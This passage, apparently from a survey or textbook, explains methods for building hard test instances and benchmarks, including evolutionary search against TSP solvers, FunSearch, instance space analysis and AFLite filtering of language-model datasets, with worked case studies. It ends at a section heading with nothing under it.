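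There are fewer useful maps than filled boxes, because the first map in a box need not favour the intended solver. On the harder features, the median map that quality diversity produced for nearest insertion had a length ratio of 0.97, so nearest insertion had an advantage of 3% or less, or none, on half of the maps. Each box also keeps only one map, even if two maps with the same features are hard for different reasons.

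Bossek and Neumann also ran the search on EAX and LKH, using maps of 500 cities and 48 hours per run. Every candidate needed an exact solution and several timed runs, so there was time for only about 2,000. For maps favouring EAX, quality diversity filled 281 boxes on the same pair of features, against 129 and 117 for two rival methods. Its median score ratio was somewhat weaker, at 0.42 against 0.38 and 0.30, so with little computing time the extra variety seems to have slightly reduced the separation between the solvers. With all the methods, it was much easier to make LKH time out than to make EAX do so.

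### Evolving programs that print instances

Nikoleit and colleagues searched for instances of the gasoline problem, a puzzle about fuel canisters, by evolving programs that generate instances rather than the instances themselves. A list of 100 coordinates is easy to mutate but hard to learn from. Their method, FunSearch, uses a language model to mutate the programs. It gives the model the source code of an earlier program and prompts it to write a similar one that scores higher, without showing it the scoring function. FunSearch then runs the new program, scores the resulting instance, and adds the program to a database from which it draws the next one to modify.

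The hardest instances often contain a lot of repetition, which programs can express. Adding random noise to every number in a list destroys the repetition, while editing a program can change all the copies at once. A person can also read the program. In Co-FunSearch, the human-assisted version, the researchers deleted parts that did not affect the score, simplified the rest, and then either tried to prove a general result or gave the simpler program back to the search.

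The work covered three problems besides the gasoline puzzle. The table shows the highest ratios found, which for local search and FunSearch are the best of 30 trials.

| Problem | Best known before | Local search | FunSearch | Co-FunSearch | Known upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 2.0 | 1.93 | 646.92 | n^O(√n) | O(2ⁿ) |
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Nested clustering (k-median) | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 | 16 |
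| Gasoline | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 | None |

The knapsack experiment concerns the Nemhauser-Ullmann algorithm, which processes the objects one at a time and keeps a list of *Pareto-optimal* loads. A load is Pareto-optimal if no other load is at least as light and at least as valuable, and strictly better in one of the two. The algorithm is efficient if no intermediate list is much longer than the final one, and nobody knew of an instance where one was. Each instance's score was therefore the length of its longest intermediate list divided by the length of its final list.

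A simplified instance from the search shows how adding objects can shrink the list. It starts with seven objects of weight 8 and value 8, and seven of weight 2 and value 1. If identical objects count separately, there are 8,256 Pareto-optimal loads. Adding one object of weight 4 and value 4, and one of weight 2 and value 2, reduces the number to 639, a ratio of about 13. The new object of weight 2 weighs the same as an old light object but is worth twice as much, so nearly every load containing an old light object drops off the list.

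Nikoleit and colleagues replaced the repeated weights with powers of two, which made the ratio grow faster than any polynomial in the number of objects. This proves that the algorithm's running time is not bounded by any polynomial in the sizes of its input and output. A separate construction has since achieved exponential growth. The original search succeeded despite a bug that undercounted some of the lists, and the proof does not depend on the search's scores.

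In the bin-packing experiment, items arrive in random order and the Best-Fit rule puts each one into the fullest bin that still has room. Local search came close to the final ratio, but its instance was a list of 13 sizes with no apparent pattern. FunSearch's winning program contained several copies of a few sizes, which the researchers simplified to m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m, in bins of capacity m(m + 1). With m = 6, for example, six items of size 7 and seven of size 6 go into bins that hold 42. Each group exactly fills one bin, so two bins are enough, but if any bin receives items of both sizes, the packing needs at least three. As m grows, a random order almost always mixes the sizes, so the ratio approaches at least 1.5. This is only 0.022 higher than local search achieved, but the structure of the new instance shows why Best-Fit fails.

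The clustering result also has a clear mechanism. A nested clustering starts with every point on its own and repeatedly merges two clusters, never undoing a merge. In the instance that Nikoleit and colleagues constructed, the initial merge that raises the clustering objective least joins a central point to a very heavy one. The central point would later serve better as the centre of the remaining points, but the merge cannot be undone. The researchers prove that even the best nested clustering can, at some level, have an objective value about 1.618 times that of an unrestricted one. Previously, the only known lower bound on this ratio was the trivial value of 1.

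The gasoline result is less complete because 4.65 is only the highest ratio among the computed instances. If their trend continued, the ratio would approach 4, 6 and 8 in the two-, three- and four-dimensional versions of the puzzle, but nobody has proved that it does.

The comparison with local search isn't entirely even, because each local search stopped after three minutes and worked with lists of a fixed length. In bin packing, the smaller language model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote worse programs on average than GPT-4.1-mini, but its best program was slightly better. More random sampling also helped. Because only the best program counts, a mutation operator can make many bad attempts if they are varied. The search kept improving when it started from a simple loop with a low score, but soon stalled when it started from the best construction in the literature, which had a high score. For some other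 problems, including the k-means version of nested clustering, the method found nothing that generalised.

### Evolving formulas that favour one algorithm

A language model can also mutate the problem statement. Ono, Harada and Miura (2026), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, evolved five-variable formulas for algorithms to minimise. Their system, LLM-EBG, searched for formulas on which a genetic algorithm outperforms differential evolution, or the reverse. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. The researchers gave the model, Llama 3.3-70B, one or two formulas from the current population and asked for a new one on which the chosen algorithm would win. Prompting with one formula served as mutation, and prompting with two served as crossover.

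Formulas can have very different scales, so the fitness uses ranks. Each of the two algorithms runs 20 times on a formula, and all 40 results are ranked from best to worst. If the favoured algorithm takes the first 20 places, its ranks add up to 210 out of 820, which gives the lowest possible fitness of 0.256. The fitness includes a penalty if the favoured algorithm finds a negative value, because otherwise the formulas could drift towards minus infinity.

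LLM-EBG reached 0.256 in eight of ten trials that sought formulas favouring the genetic algorithm, and in nine of ten that sought formulas favouring differential evolution. Ono and colleagues also ran a random search, in which the same model wrote formulas without seeing any earlier results. It succeeded in only three of the ten trials for the genetic algorithm, but in all ten for differential evolution. Conventional genetic programming, which mutates formulas as trees of symbols, succeeded in none of the trials for the genetic algorithm and all ten for differential evolution. Differential evolution usually wins on problems of this type, so almost any method finds formulas that suit it, and only the trials for the genetic algorithm test the search.

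A perfect rank score can also reflect a tiny difference. In one successful trial for the genetic algorithm, the best values the two algorithms found were both 0.270 to three significant figures. In two of the trials for differential evolution, the best values were equally close. One algorithm won every time, but for most practical purposes the two solved these problems equally well. In three trials, genetic programming ended with something even less useful as a test item, a constant such as the absolute value of sinh(2), which has no variables to optimise.

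The formulas that favoured the genetic algorithm tended to change much faster in some directions than in others. Ono and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety that the genetic algorithm keeps in its population, which helps it explore such uneven surfaces. This is plausible, but they did not rescale the variables to see whether the advantage disappeared. They also ran each algorithm with a single group of settings, so the pattern may reflect those settings more than the two methods.

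### Evolving heuristics and instances together

All of these searches keep the target solvers fixed. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) changes the solvers as well as the instances. Its solvers are heuristics written by a language model, and each is a short program that builds a solution step by step. MOSAIC uses a grid like Bossek and Neumann's, and each cell stores up to three instances and the heuristic that does best on them.

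In each round, MOSAIC selects pairs of heuristics that do well in distant parts of the grid. For each pair, a language model writes a function that generates and alters instances. An evolutionary loop then uses this function to search for instances on which the first heuristic loses badly to the second, and vice versa. If one heuristic never wins, the other takes over its cells. Otherwise, MOSAIC trains a *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no tests on an instance's features, to predict the winner. Only instances for which the prediction is correct enter the grid. The language model then compares the two heuristics, describes what each does well, and uses these notes to write new ones.

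Gungordu and colleagues tested the instance generator separately on maps of 50 cities, with 5,000 heuristic evaluations per method. The generator filled 33% of the grid, compared with 25% for Bossek and Neumann's method. Five traditional heuristics produced tours that were on average 182% longer than the optimum on the generator's maps, compared with 148% on the older method's maps. Both the language model and the loop contributed. A single call to the model without the loop filled 28% of the grid but gave easier maps, with tours averaging 141% longer than the optimum. The loop with conventional mutations filled 12% of the grid, and tours on its maps averaged 150% longer than the optimum.

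The heuristics improved too. With GPT-5-nano as the language model, Gungordu and colleagues took the best result from each run's top five heuristics on every test map. On 200-city maps, these tours averaged 11.0% longer than the optimum, compared with 14.1% for the strongest rival system. However, the hard maps are hard mainly for simple heuristics. Gungordu and colleagues obtained their reference tours from LKH-3, a version of the solver that Bossek and Neumann used as a target.

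### When a pattern explains difficulty

A pattern in evolved instances may show what makes a problem hard, or only where one solver is weak. Clusters are a good test case because van Hemert's second solver was designed to compensate for them. On the clustered maps evolved to be hard for Chained Lin-Kernighan, the second solver made 8.4 times fewer exchanges than Chained Lin-Kernighan, but it already made 6.6 times fewer on random maps. If clusters were the main reason the evolved maps were hard, its advantage should have grown far more. Either the compensation does little about clusters in particular, or much of the difficulty comes from some other feature of the evolved maps.

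Solvers that work in different ways provide a stronger test than two variants of one method. *A new benchmark set for Traveling salesman problem and Hamiltonian cycle problem* (2018) contains small networks, built by hand or by modifying random ones. The task is to find a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a round trip along existing links that visits every point once. Four solvers attempted 100 relabelled copies of each network. Having very few Hamiltonian cycles does not make a network hard for every solver. On one network with 1,002 points and exactly three such cycles, the exact solver Concorde, Chained Lin-Kernighan and LKH failed on every copy, but a specialised heuristic solved all 100, in about 21 minutes each.

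Another network, with 1,000 points, has only one cycle, and Concorde solved every copy in an average of 47 seconds. In that family, a solver can rule out links one at a time until only the cycle is left. Chained Lin-Kernighan does not exploit this and failed every time. A third family also has a single cycle, but almost every point has at least four links, which makes it harder to rule links out. Nearly every attempt by every solver failed on that family. The number of solutions is therefore a poor explanation of difficulty by itself, but a better one when combined with a reason why solvers cannot narrow down the possibilities.

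In *Evolving Binary Constraint Satisfaction Problem Instances that are Difficult to Solve*, van Hemert evolved problems in which a solver must choose values for variables without breaking any rule about pairs of them. The hardest ones appeared at a particular *tightness* (the share of value pairs that the rules forbid), where researchers had already conjectured they would. Because that conjecture did not come from the search, the result is better evidence about the problem than a pattern noticed afterwards.

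The proof for the bin-packing family shows exactly why Best-Fit wastes a bin for every m, including sizes that no search could examine. *Evolving heuristically difficult instances of combinatorial problems* (2009) describes the same way of moving from small instances to large ones. The search needs an exact solver, which limits it to small instances, but these can reveal a misleading pattern that researchers then reproduce at larger sizes. Such a proof covers only one algorithm, however, and the items that defeat Best-Fit are trivial to pack for a person who can see them all in advance and sort them by size.

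Finding one algorithm's weak spot is still useful if it leads to a repair. *Evolutionary search for difficult problem instances* (2011) deals with dispatching rules, which determine which waiting job a machine processes next. It searches for instances on which a rule does badly because of a single wrong decision, so that a designer can see what to change. The designer can then test the explanation by trying the changed rule on fresh instances. MOSAIC automates much of this cycle, though its evolved instances seem to contribute much less than its grid. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the original training instances throughout, the resulting heuristics' average gap to the optimum rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. When they removed the grid, the gap rose to 13.12%.

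## Instance space analysis

Instance space analysis places many instances on one map and marks where each algorithm does well. Evolving instances against one solver only exposes a weakness, while the map also helps show how far that weakness extends and which other solver would do better. The method extends the algorithm selection problem, which John Rice formulated in 1976, originally for programs that solve partial differential equations.

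### From choosing an algorithm to mapping instances

Rice's framework, as Smith-Miles and Muñoz present it, has four parts. The problem space contains all possible instances. The feature space describes each instance x by a list of measurements, f(x). The algorithm space contains the available algorithms, and the performance space records y(α, x), the result of running algorithm α on instance x. The task is to learn a rule for picking the algorithm likely to do best on an instance from f(x) alone, using data from instances on which every algorithm has already been run.

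Such a rule can select algorithms well without showing why one outperforms another, and its quality is limited by the instances used to train it. Smith-Miles and her co-workers therefore added a two-dimensional map of the instances, an estimate of the map's outer boundary, a *footprint* for each algorithm (the region where it is inferred to perform well), and a way to generate instances for empty parts of the map. Their software does most of this in six steps (PRELIM, SIFTED, PILOT, CLOISTER, PYTHIA and TRACE).

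Smith-Miles and Muñoz illustrate the steps with university timetabling, where an algorithm must assign lectures to rooms and times with as few conflicts as possible. They collected 8,199 instances, measured 32 features of each, and ran two strong algorithms from a 2007 competition. SACP is based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse timetable to escape a dead end. TSCS is based on tabu search, which avoids returning to timetables it recently tried. SACP won on 26% of the instances, TSCS won on 29%, and they tied on 45%, so by the usual standard they are about equally good.

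### Deciding what counts as good

PRELIM first labels each algorithm's result on each instance as good or not good, using a criterion set by the user. The criterion can be absolute, such as an error rate of at most 20%, or relative, such as a result within 5% of the best algorithm's. In the timetabling study, only the best result counted as good, and a tie counted as good for both algorithms.

Smith-Miles and Muñoz admit that the choice of criterion for good performance is somewhat arbitrary and strongly influences the final map. An absolute threshold can count an algorithm as good when it has learned nothing. If 85% of the cases in a medical dataset are healthy, a classifier that labels every case healthy has an error rate of 15%, which meets a threshold of 20%. A relative threshold can count an algorithm as failing when it is only trivially worse than the best one, or count a terrible result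 as good because every other algorithm did worse. Anyone reading a footprint needs to know which criterion produced it and, ideally, whether it holds under a different one.

PRELIM also prepares the data for the later steps. It limits extreme feature values to within five interquartile ranges of the median, applies a power transformation to make skewed distributions more symmetrical, and rescales everything to mean zero and standard deviation one.

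### Choosing the features

SIFTED reduces the list of features. For each algorithm, it keeps the feature most strongly correlated with performance. It also keeps any other feature that has a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, with at least one algorithm's performance. It then groups features that carry similar information, with ten groups as the default, and tries combinations that take one feature from each group. For each combination, it makes a rough two-dimensional projection and trains random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to predict from that projection where each algorithm does well. It selects the combination that gives the fewest prediction errors. In the timetabling study, SIFTED kept seven of the 32 features.

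An ordinary correlation detects only a steady rise or a steady fall. Adding clusters to a travelling salesman map, for instance, makes the problem harder up to a peak and easier beyond it, so the correlation between the number of clusters and effort could be close to zero even though the number predicts effort well. SIFTED might then discard that feature. The designer can avoid this by supplying the distance from the peak as a feature, but only if someone already knows the peak exists.

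### Projecting the instances onto a plane

PILOT makes the map itself. It looks for the matrices A, B and C that minimise

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF.

Each ‖·‖² is a sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix. For the timetabling study, the matrices are:

| Matrix | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| F | 7 × 8,199 | The selected features of every instance |
| Y | 2 × 8,199 | The performance of both algorithms on every instance |
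| A | 2 × 7 | The weights that turn seven features into two coordinates |
| Z | 2 × 8,199 | The position of every instance on the map |
| B | 7 × 2 | The weights that estimate the features from the position |
| C | 2 × 2 | The weights that estimate the performance from the position |

The first term is small if an instance's features can be recovered from its position on the map, and the second is small if the algorithms' results on that instance can be recovered from it. Since B and C are linear, PILOT favours maps on which each feature and each algorithm's performance rises steadily from one side to the other. People can then see from the map, for example, that instances get harder towards the bottom left.

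Principal component analysis, the standard method for such projections, preserves as much variation in the features as possible and ignores performance. *Instance spaces for machine learning classification* (Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues, 2018) compared it with PILOT on 235 datasets and found that the total error was 9% higher with principal components. PILOT's solution is not unique, because stretching or rotating the map and adjusting B and C to match leaves the error unchanged. The software therefore computes 30 solutions and keeps the one in which distances between instances correlate best with their distances in the full feature space.

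The timetabling map reduces seven features to two coordinates, so it loses information. One standard deviation more slack (spare seats in the rooms) moves an instance 0.67 units to the right and 1.07 up. One standard deviation more room options per course moves it 0.72 to the right and 1.14 up, almost the same direction. An instance with one standard deviation more slack and 0.94 standard deviations fewer room options per course therefore lands almost exactly where it was. There are five independent ways to change the seven features without moving an instance at all, so neighbours on the map may be quite different problems.

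### Drawing the boundary

CLOISTER estimates how far the map extends beyond the collected instances. It takes the lowest and highest value of each feature, forms every combination of these extremes, and removes those that are unlikely given the correlations between features. It then projects the remaining combinations with the matrix A and draws the smallest convex outline around them.

Suppose that the number of courses runs from 20 to 100, the number of weekly lectures from 50 to 400, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The user has told CLOISTER to act on correlations above 0.7. There are four corners:

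| Courses | Lectures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | Kept |
| 100 | 400 | Kept |
| 100 | 50 | Removed |
| 20 | 400 | Removed |

If the correlation had been strongly negative, CLOISTER would have removed the other two corners. These two features alone leave two corners, which form only a line. Adding a third feature unrelated to either leaves four corners, whose projection can enclose an area. With m features there are 2^m corners before pruning.

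CLOISTER removes both corners because nothing like them is common in the data, though only one is impossible. No university can have 100 courses and 50 lectures, because every course needs at least one lecture. A timetable of 20 courses with 20 lectures each would be very odd but possible. The lowest and highest values normally come from the data too, unless the user knows the true limits, such as 0 and 1 for a network's density.

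The boundary of an instance space suggests where it might be worth looking for new instances. Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe it as a line beyond which no instance can theoretically exist, but this is too strong for most applications. A new instance can fall outside the boundary if it has a more extreme feature value or an unusual combination of feature values, and a point inside the boundary may not correspond to any real instance.

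### Predictions and footprints

For each algorithm, PYTHIA trains a support vector machine, a classifier that divides the map into regions of predicted good and bad performance. Given a new instance, it recommends the algorithm whose classifier predicts success. If several classifiers do, it chooses the algorithm whose classifier has the highest precision, meaning that its predictions of success are most often right. If none does, it recommends the algorithm with the best average performance.

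On the timetabling instances, always using TSCS gives the best available result 74.4% of the time, and using the algorithm PYTHIA selects does so 87.7% of the time. However, the average number of conflicts falls only from 949.9 with TSCS to 948.9 with PYTHIA, and a perfect selector would reach 948.1. On most of the instances where PYTHIA improves the choice, the algorithms must have been nearly tied.

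TRACE then draws the footprints from the observed results. It finds dense clusters of instances on which an algorithm did well, ignores isolated ones, and draws a tight outline around each cluster. Three numbers describe the resulting footprint:

- *Area* is its size as a share of the region that the instances occupy.
- *Density* is the number of instances per unit of area, compared with the average for the whole region.
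- *Purity* is the share of the instances inside the footprint on which the algorithm did well.

For example, suppose 100 instances occupy an area of 20 units, and a footprint of 5 units contains 40 of them, 36 with good results. The footprint's area is 25%, its density is 160% (8 instances per unit against an average of 5), and its purity is 90%. TRACE also draws a second set of footprints showing where each algorithm is the best. Where two of these overlap, it removes the overlap from the footprint of the algorithm with the lower purity there.

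In the timetabling study, SACP's footprint for best performance covers 36.5% of the region and TSCS's covers 29.6%, although TSCS won on more instances. SACP's wins are spread more thinly, with a density of 89% compared with 116% for TSCS. A large footprint means that an algorithm wins on many kinds of instance, as defined by the chosen features. The algorithm may not win more often at a real university, because real timetables may all come from one small part of the map.

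The map showed that the collection was lopsided. The 21 real timetables, from the University of Udine, had far fewer conflicts between teachers than the randomly generated ones and lay apart from them on the map. Neither algorithm was consistently better near the real timetables. SACP did best where slack was high and TSCS where it was moderate, which the overall percentages did not show.

### Turning gaps into targets

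An empty area inside the boundary may mean that such instances are impossible, or that nobody has made any. To find out, researchers choose a target point z\* in the gap and evolve instances towards it. The search works like those in the previous section, except that the number it tries to improve, here by making it smaller, is the distance

d(x) = ‖A f(x) − z\*‖.

This search aims at one chosen point at a time and does not reward difficulty, so it may produce an easy instance. An easy instance is still useful because it shows that the gap is not a region of failure. Quality diversity methods also aim for variety, but they fill a whole grid in one run.

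After adding the new instances, researchers repeat the analysis from feature selection onwards, so the axes usually change. They stop when no gaps remain and new features no longer improve the explanation of algorithm performance. Crowded areas can distort the result as much as empty ones. Alipour, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2022), in *Enhanced instance space analysis for the maximum flow problem*, point out that a surplus of similar instances can bias the choice of features, the projection and the classifiers. They remove some redundant instances before the analysis, but each removal leaves less evidence about how the algorithms perform in that area.

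### Where the hard knapsack problems are

In 2005, David Pisinger asked where the hard knapsack problems are and proposed several new classes of them. Smith-Miles, Christiansen and Muñoz (2021) returned to the question in *Revisiting where are the hard knapsack problems? via Instance Space Analysis* by mapping problem instances. They generated 200 instances from each of 20 classes, all with 1,000 objects, and timed three exact solvers. EXPKNAP explores possible packings and abandons those that cannot beat the best so far. MINKNAP and COMBO use dynamic programming and focus on a small core of objects whose inclusion is in doubt. The researchers counted a solver's time as good if it was within 20% of the fastest.

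The software chose eight of 44 features. The instances that were hard for MINKNAP and COMBO formed two clusters towards the bottom of the map. In one, an object's value was closely tied to its weight. In the other, many objects had exactly the same value per unit of weight. In both, few objects were clearly better than others, and a solver could include or exclude few of them in advance.

Smith-Miles and colleagues then set 26 target points, some in gaps and some on the estimated boundary, mostly in directions where they expected hard instances. One genetic algorithm changed the objects' values directly and produced 260 instances. Four others tuned the settings of generators based on known hard classes and produced 1,040. The direct method mostly reached areas that were already populated. The tuned generators extended the map further, but each one's instances stayed close to the class it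 was based on.

The table gives solving times in milliseconds for some of the original and evolved sets, with the longest time in brackets.

| Instances | COMBO | MINKNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Values unrelated to weights | 0.03 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.21) |
| Value equal to weight, all weights even | 0.07 (0.22) | 651 (3,390) |
| Value is weight rounded up to a multiple of 3, heavy objects only | 21.2 (187) | 24.7 (178) |
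| Evolved by changing values directly | 0.99 (18.3) | 1.90 (35.9) |
| Evolved with a tuned rounding generator | 6.57 (358) | 12.1 (357) |

COMBO's slowest instance came from the evolved sets and took almost twice as long as any of the original 4,000, although the search had targeted only locations on the map. On average, however, the evolved instances were easier than the hardest original class. The second row shows that difficulty can depend on the solver. MINKNAP took about 9,000 times as long as COMBO when all the weights were even, probably because COMBO checks whether the weights share a common factor and divides it out.

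The first map also put one class in a misleading place. The instances in the third row, the hardest for COMBO, appeared next to the cluster with closely tied values and weights, although structurally they belonged with the other cluster. A single feature, the value of the least valuable object, caused this placement. When Smith-Miles and colleagues rebuilt the map with the evolved instances, the software selected ten features, including five used in the first map, and this class moved closer to the instances it structurally resembled.

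PYTHIA recommended COMBO everywhere on both maps except in a small area of easy instances, where it recommended MINKNAP. On one easy class, MINKNAP averaged 0.05 milliseconds and COMBO 0.06. Under the relative threshold, that difference can count as a failure for COMBO, though no user would notice it. Calculating the features needed to choose a solver this way often takes longer than solving the problem.

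Smith-Miles and colleagues take the similarity of the two maps as a sign that the analysis has converged. This is modest evidence because three quarters of the instances on the second map were also on the first, and most of the new ones came from generators modelled on the old classes. The researchers also warn against applying the results to problems with much larger weights or many more objects.

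### A map of classification datasets

In machine-learning classification, each instance is a whole dataset, and the algorithm learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Muñoz and colleagues ran ten standard classifiers with default settings on 235 datasets, most from the widely used UCI repository. They counted an error rate of at most 20% as good.

They began with 509 features and looked for ones that respond to known causes of difficulty. For example, they relabelled a dataset so that a flat surface separated the classes, then checked which features changed. They tested twelve such difficulties on six small datasets and added features common in earlier research. They then kept ten features that were related to performance but not too closely related to one another.

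The resulting map accounts for the errors of some classifiers much better than those of others. A linear trend across it explained 81% of the variation in error for k-nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, but only 37% for quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. A nonlinear model that used all ten features explained 93% for quadratic discriminant analysis. That figure may be too high, since Muñoz and colleagues do not state whether it comes from held-out data. Even so, the features seem to contain much information about this classifier's error that a two-dimensional linear map loses.

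The decision-tree program J48 had the largest footprint for good performance, at 63.7% of the occupied area, and quadratic discriminant analysis had the smallest, at 8.5%. Most of the other footprints overlapped heavily. At least half of the classifiers did well on the datasets in just over half of the area, so most of the collection did little to distinguish them. In one sparse region, only J48 did well on one dataset, and none of the ten classifiers did well on its nearest neighbours. One dataset is too little evidence to tell whether J48 has a real strength there, so the region is a natural target for new datasets.

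Muñoz and colleagues made datasets to order by drawing examples from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and using a search to adjust the mixture until the dataset's features matched a target. They first tried to imitate Iris, a classic dataset with 150 flowers, four measurements per flower and three species. They ran the search ten times to match Iris's ten features and ten times to match its two map coordinates. Across the 20 resulting datasets, the classifiers' error rates differed from those on Iris by about 3 percentage points on average, and the difference tended to be larger for datasets farther from the target.

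Four of the datasets generated to match the target coordinates did so almost exactly, but algorithms did not perform on all of them as they did on Iris. On one, linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with flat surfaces, had an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 1.3% on Iris. On another, the decision-tree method CART had an error rate of 13.3%, compared with 4.0% on Iris. Matching a point on the map therefore constrains a dataset less than matching a point in the full feature space, and results on one dataset that fills a gap do not establish how algorithms would perform on others in the same place.

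In a second experiment, the search started from random datasets the same size as Iris and was given target points spread across the map. It moved towards distant targets but did not reach all of them. Muñoz and colleagues could not tell whether datasets of that size cannot exist at the missed targets or whether the search needed more computing time. The same uncertainty applies to any gap that a search fails to fill.

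### Predicting beyond the map

In *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (December 2025), Sharman and Hassini tested whether a map of small instances can guide the choice of algorithm for large ones. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another, and the task is to find the largest. They built the map from 6,138 networks, using five of 35 candidate features, and ran three exact algorithms, a fast heuristic called FastWClq and a neural network called HGS. The exact algorithm MOMC scored best on 74.7% of the networks. This figure is a share of the networks rather than of the map's area, and 81% of the networks came from a single collection.

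Sharman and Hassini then applied the trained classifiers to 34 much larger networks, with a median of 945 points compared with 47 in training. They report that the classifiers picked the best algorithm for 30 of the 34. But their results table shows a different algorithm beating the predicted one on seven networks, so the classifiers were right for at most 27. Always choosing FastWClq would have been right for at least 20. The map still helped. The classifiers correctly picked FastWClq or HGS for 19 networks, although those two had almost never been best in training.

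The definition of "best" partly explains this. An algorithm's score is its relative running time divided by the relative size of the clique it finds, so a fast algorithm can win with a poor answer. On one test network, HGS counted as best with a clique of 32 points found in 42 seconds, although another algorithm had found one of 45 points. A user who needs the largest clique would want a map based on a different definition of "best".

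The test networks also show why the boundary is only provisional. One of the five features, the spread of the eigenvalues of a network's Laplacian matrix, cannot exceed the number of points in the network. The largest training network had 492 points, so the feature could not exceed 492 in the training data. The largest test network had 4,000 points with an average of about 3,700 links each, which puts the feature above 3,700. A boundary based on the training data could not have allowed for this network.

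### What a map of language-model items would need

For questions put to language models, the table of results is the easiest part to obtain, since researchers already have thousands of models' answers to standard benchmarks. Where results are missing, *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (Zhong, Yi and Ye, 2025) describes a way to estimate them. The method runs a new model on a few informative items and predicts the rest from how other models did, much as a recommendation system predicts which products a customer will like. But predicted results cannot replace real ones in a footprint, because they would miss a weakness peculiar to the new model.

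A map would also need a definition of good performance. A pass rate of 50% might be enough for comparing models, but a user who relies on every answer might want 99%, which takes far more attempts per item to establish. As in the timetabling and clique studies, the two thresholds could give the same model very different footprints.

Choosing features is the hardest part. Features should describe the item without depending on whether the target solved it, and they should predict performance. An item's wording predicts performance poorly, as Paquin and Jain found with MMLU questions. The 18 rubrics of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues are a better starting point. They would give CLOISTER 262,144 corners. Items in many of these corners, such as those that need very deep reasoning but no specialist knowledge, would be uncommon in existing benchmarks but possible to write.

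Features could also come from inside a model. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) tests whether language models' internal representations can replace handmade features of optimisation problems, using instances from earlier instance space studies. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. This method works for any text benchmark. But such features describe an item as one model represents it, so an item that the model represents incorrectly might be put in the wrong place on the map.

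The projection may need less new work. In *Representing LLMs in Prompt Semantic Task Space*, Kashani, Mendelson and Nemcovsky represent each model as a linear operator on a space of prompts and use the operator to predict which prompts the model will handle well. The operator resembles PILOT's matrix C, which estimates performance from an instance's position. But projecting to two dimensions would probably lose even more information for language than it does for timetables, because questions differ in many more ways.

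Filling the gaps would be harder for language-model items than for optimisation problems, where a program can move a knapsack instance across the map by changing a few values. A program could prompt a model to write a question with, say, reasoning at level 5 and specialist knowledge at level 1, then rate the question and revise it until the ratings match. The question would still need a source for the correct answer and a separate check that answering it requires the reasoning and knowledge that the ratings indicate.

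## Selecting the items that models fail

The simplest way to search for hard items is to run a model on a pool of existing questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. These questions already have answers, so the search doesn't need a new source of them. Papers on this method often call the model the *adversary*, because its failures determine which questions go into the test.

### How AFLite works

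Researchers first filtered datasets this way to remove shortcuts. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the second sentence should do no better than guessing, which gets about a third right. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), the language model RoBERTa got 72.0% right from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote those sentences had left clues in their wording.

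AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes items that such clues give away, and nobody has to identify the clues first. It was introduced with *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense pronoun puzzles, and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items for this.
2. Run each remaining item through the model once and store its *representation*, the list of numbers that the model computes just before it answers.
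3. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the answers in one part from the representations, and let it predict the answers in the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each item a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
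6. Go back to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose an item is in the prediction part of 40 splits and the classifiers get it right 36 times. Its score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for removal. The average score over all items estimates the classifiers' accuracy on the dataset, and removing high-scoring items lowers that accuracy. Finding the subset with the lowest accuracy would require comparing exponentially many subsets, so AFLite uses this greedy approximation. Repeating the rounds helps. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a version of SNLI filtered in a single round with a single classifier, and 62.6% on a version of the same size filtered with the full procedure.

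RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original SNLI. The filter cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random items, so the smaller training set explains little of the fall in its score. The version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence dropped to 48.5%, still well above the one-third expected by chance, so some clues remained. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed items that were easy for legitimate reasons.

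A filter also removes only the clues that its own model can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice items until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them correctly with the question hidden. Under the same condition, GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it did so by answering A to nearly every item rather than by using clues in the wording.

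Researchers who know which cues they want to remove can do better by targeting them directly. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) compared AFLite with an audit of six surface cues on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With 476 pairs of answers left, the cues still separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the audit, where 0.5 is chance. AFLite removes the items that are easiest for its classifiers, whether a cue or real understanding makes them easy.

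### Effects on scores and rankings

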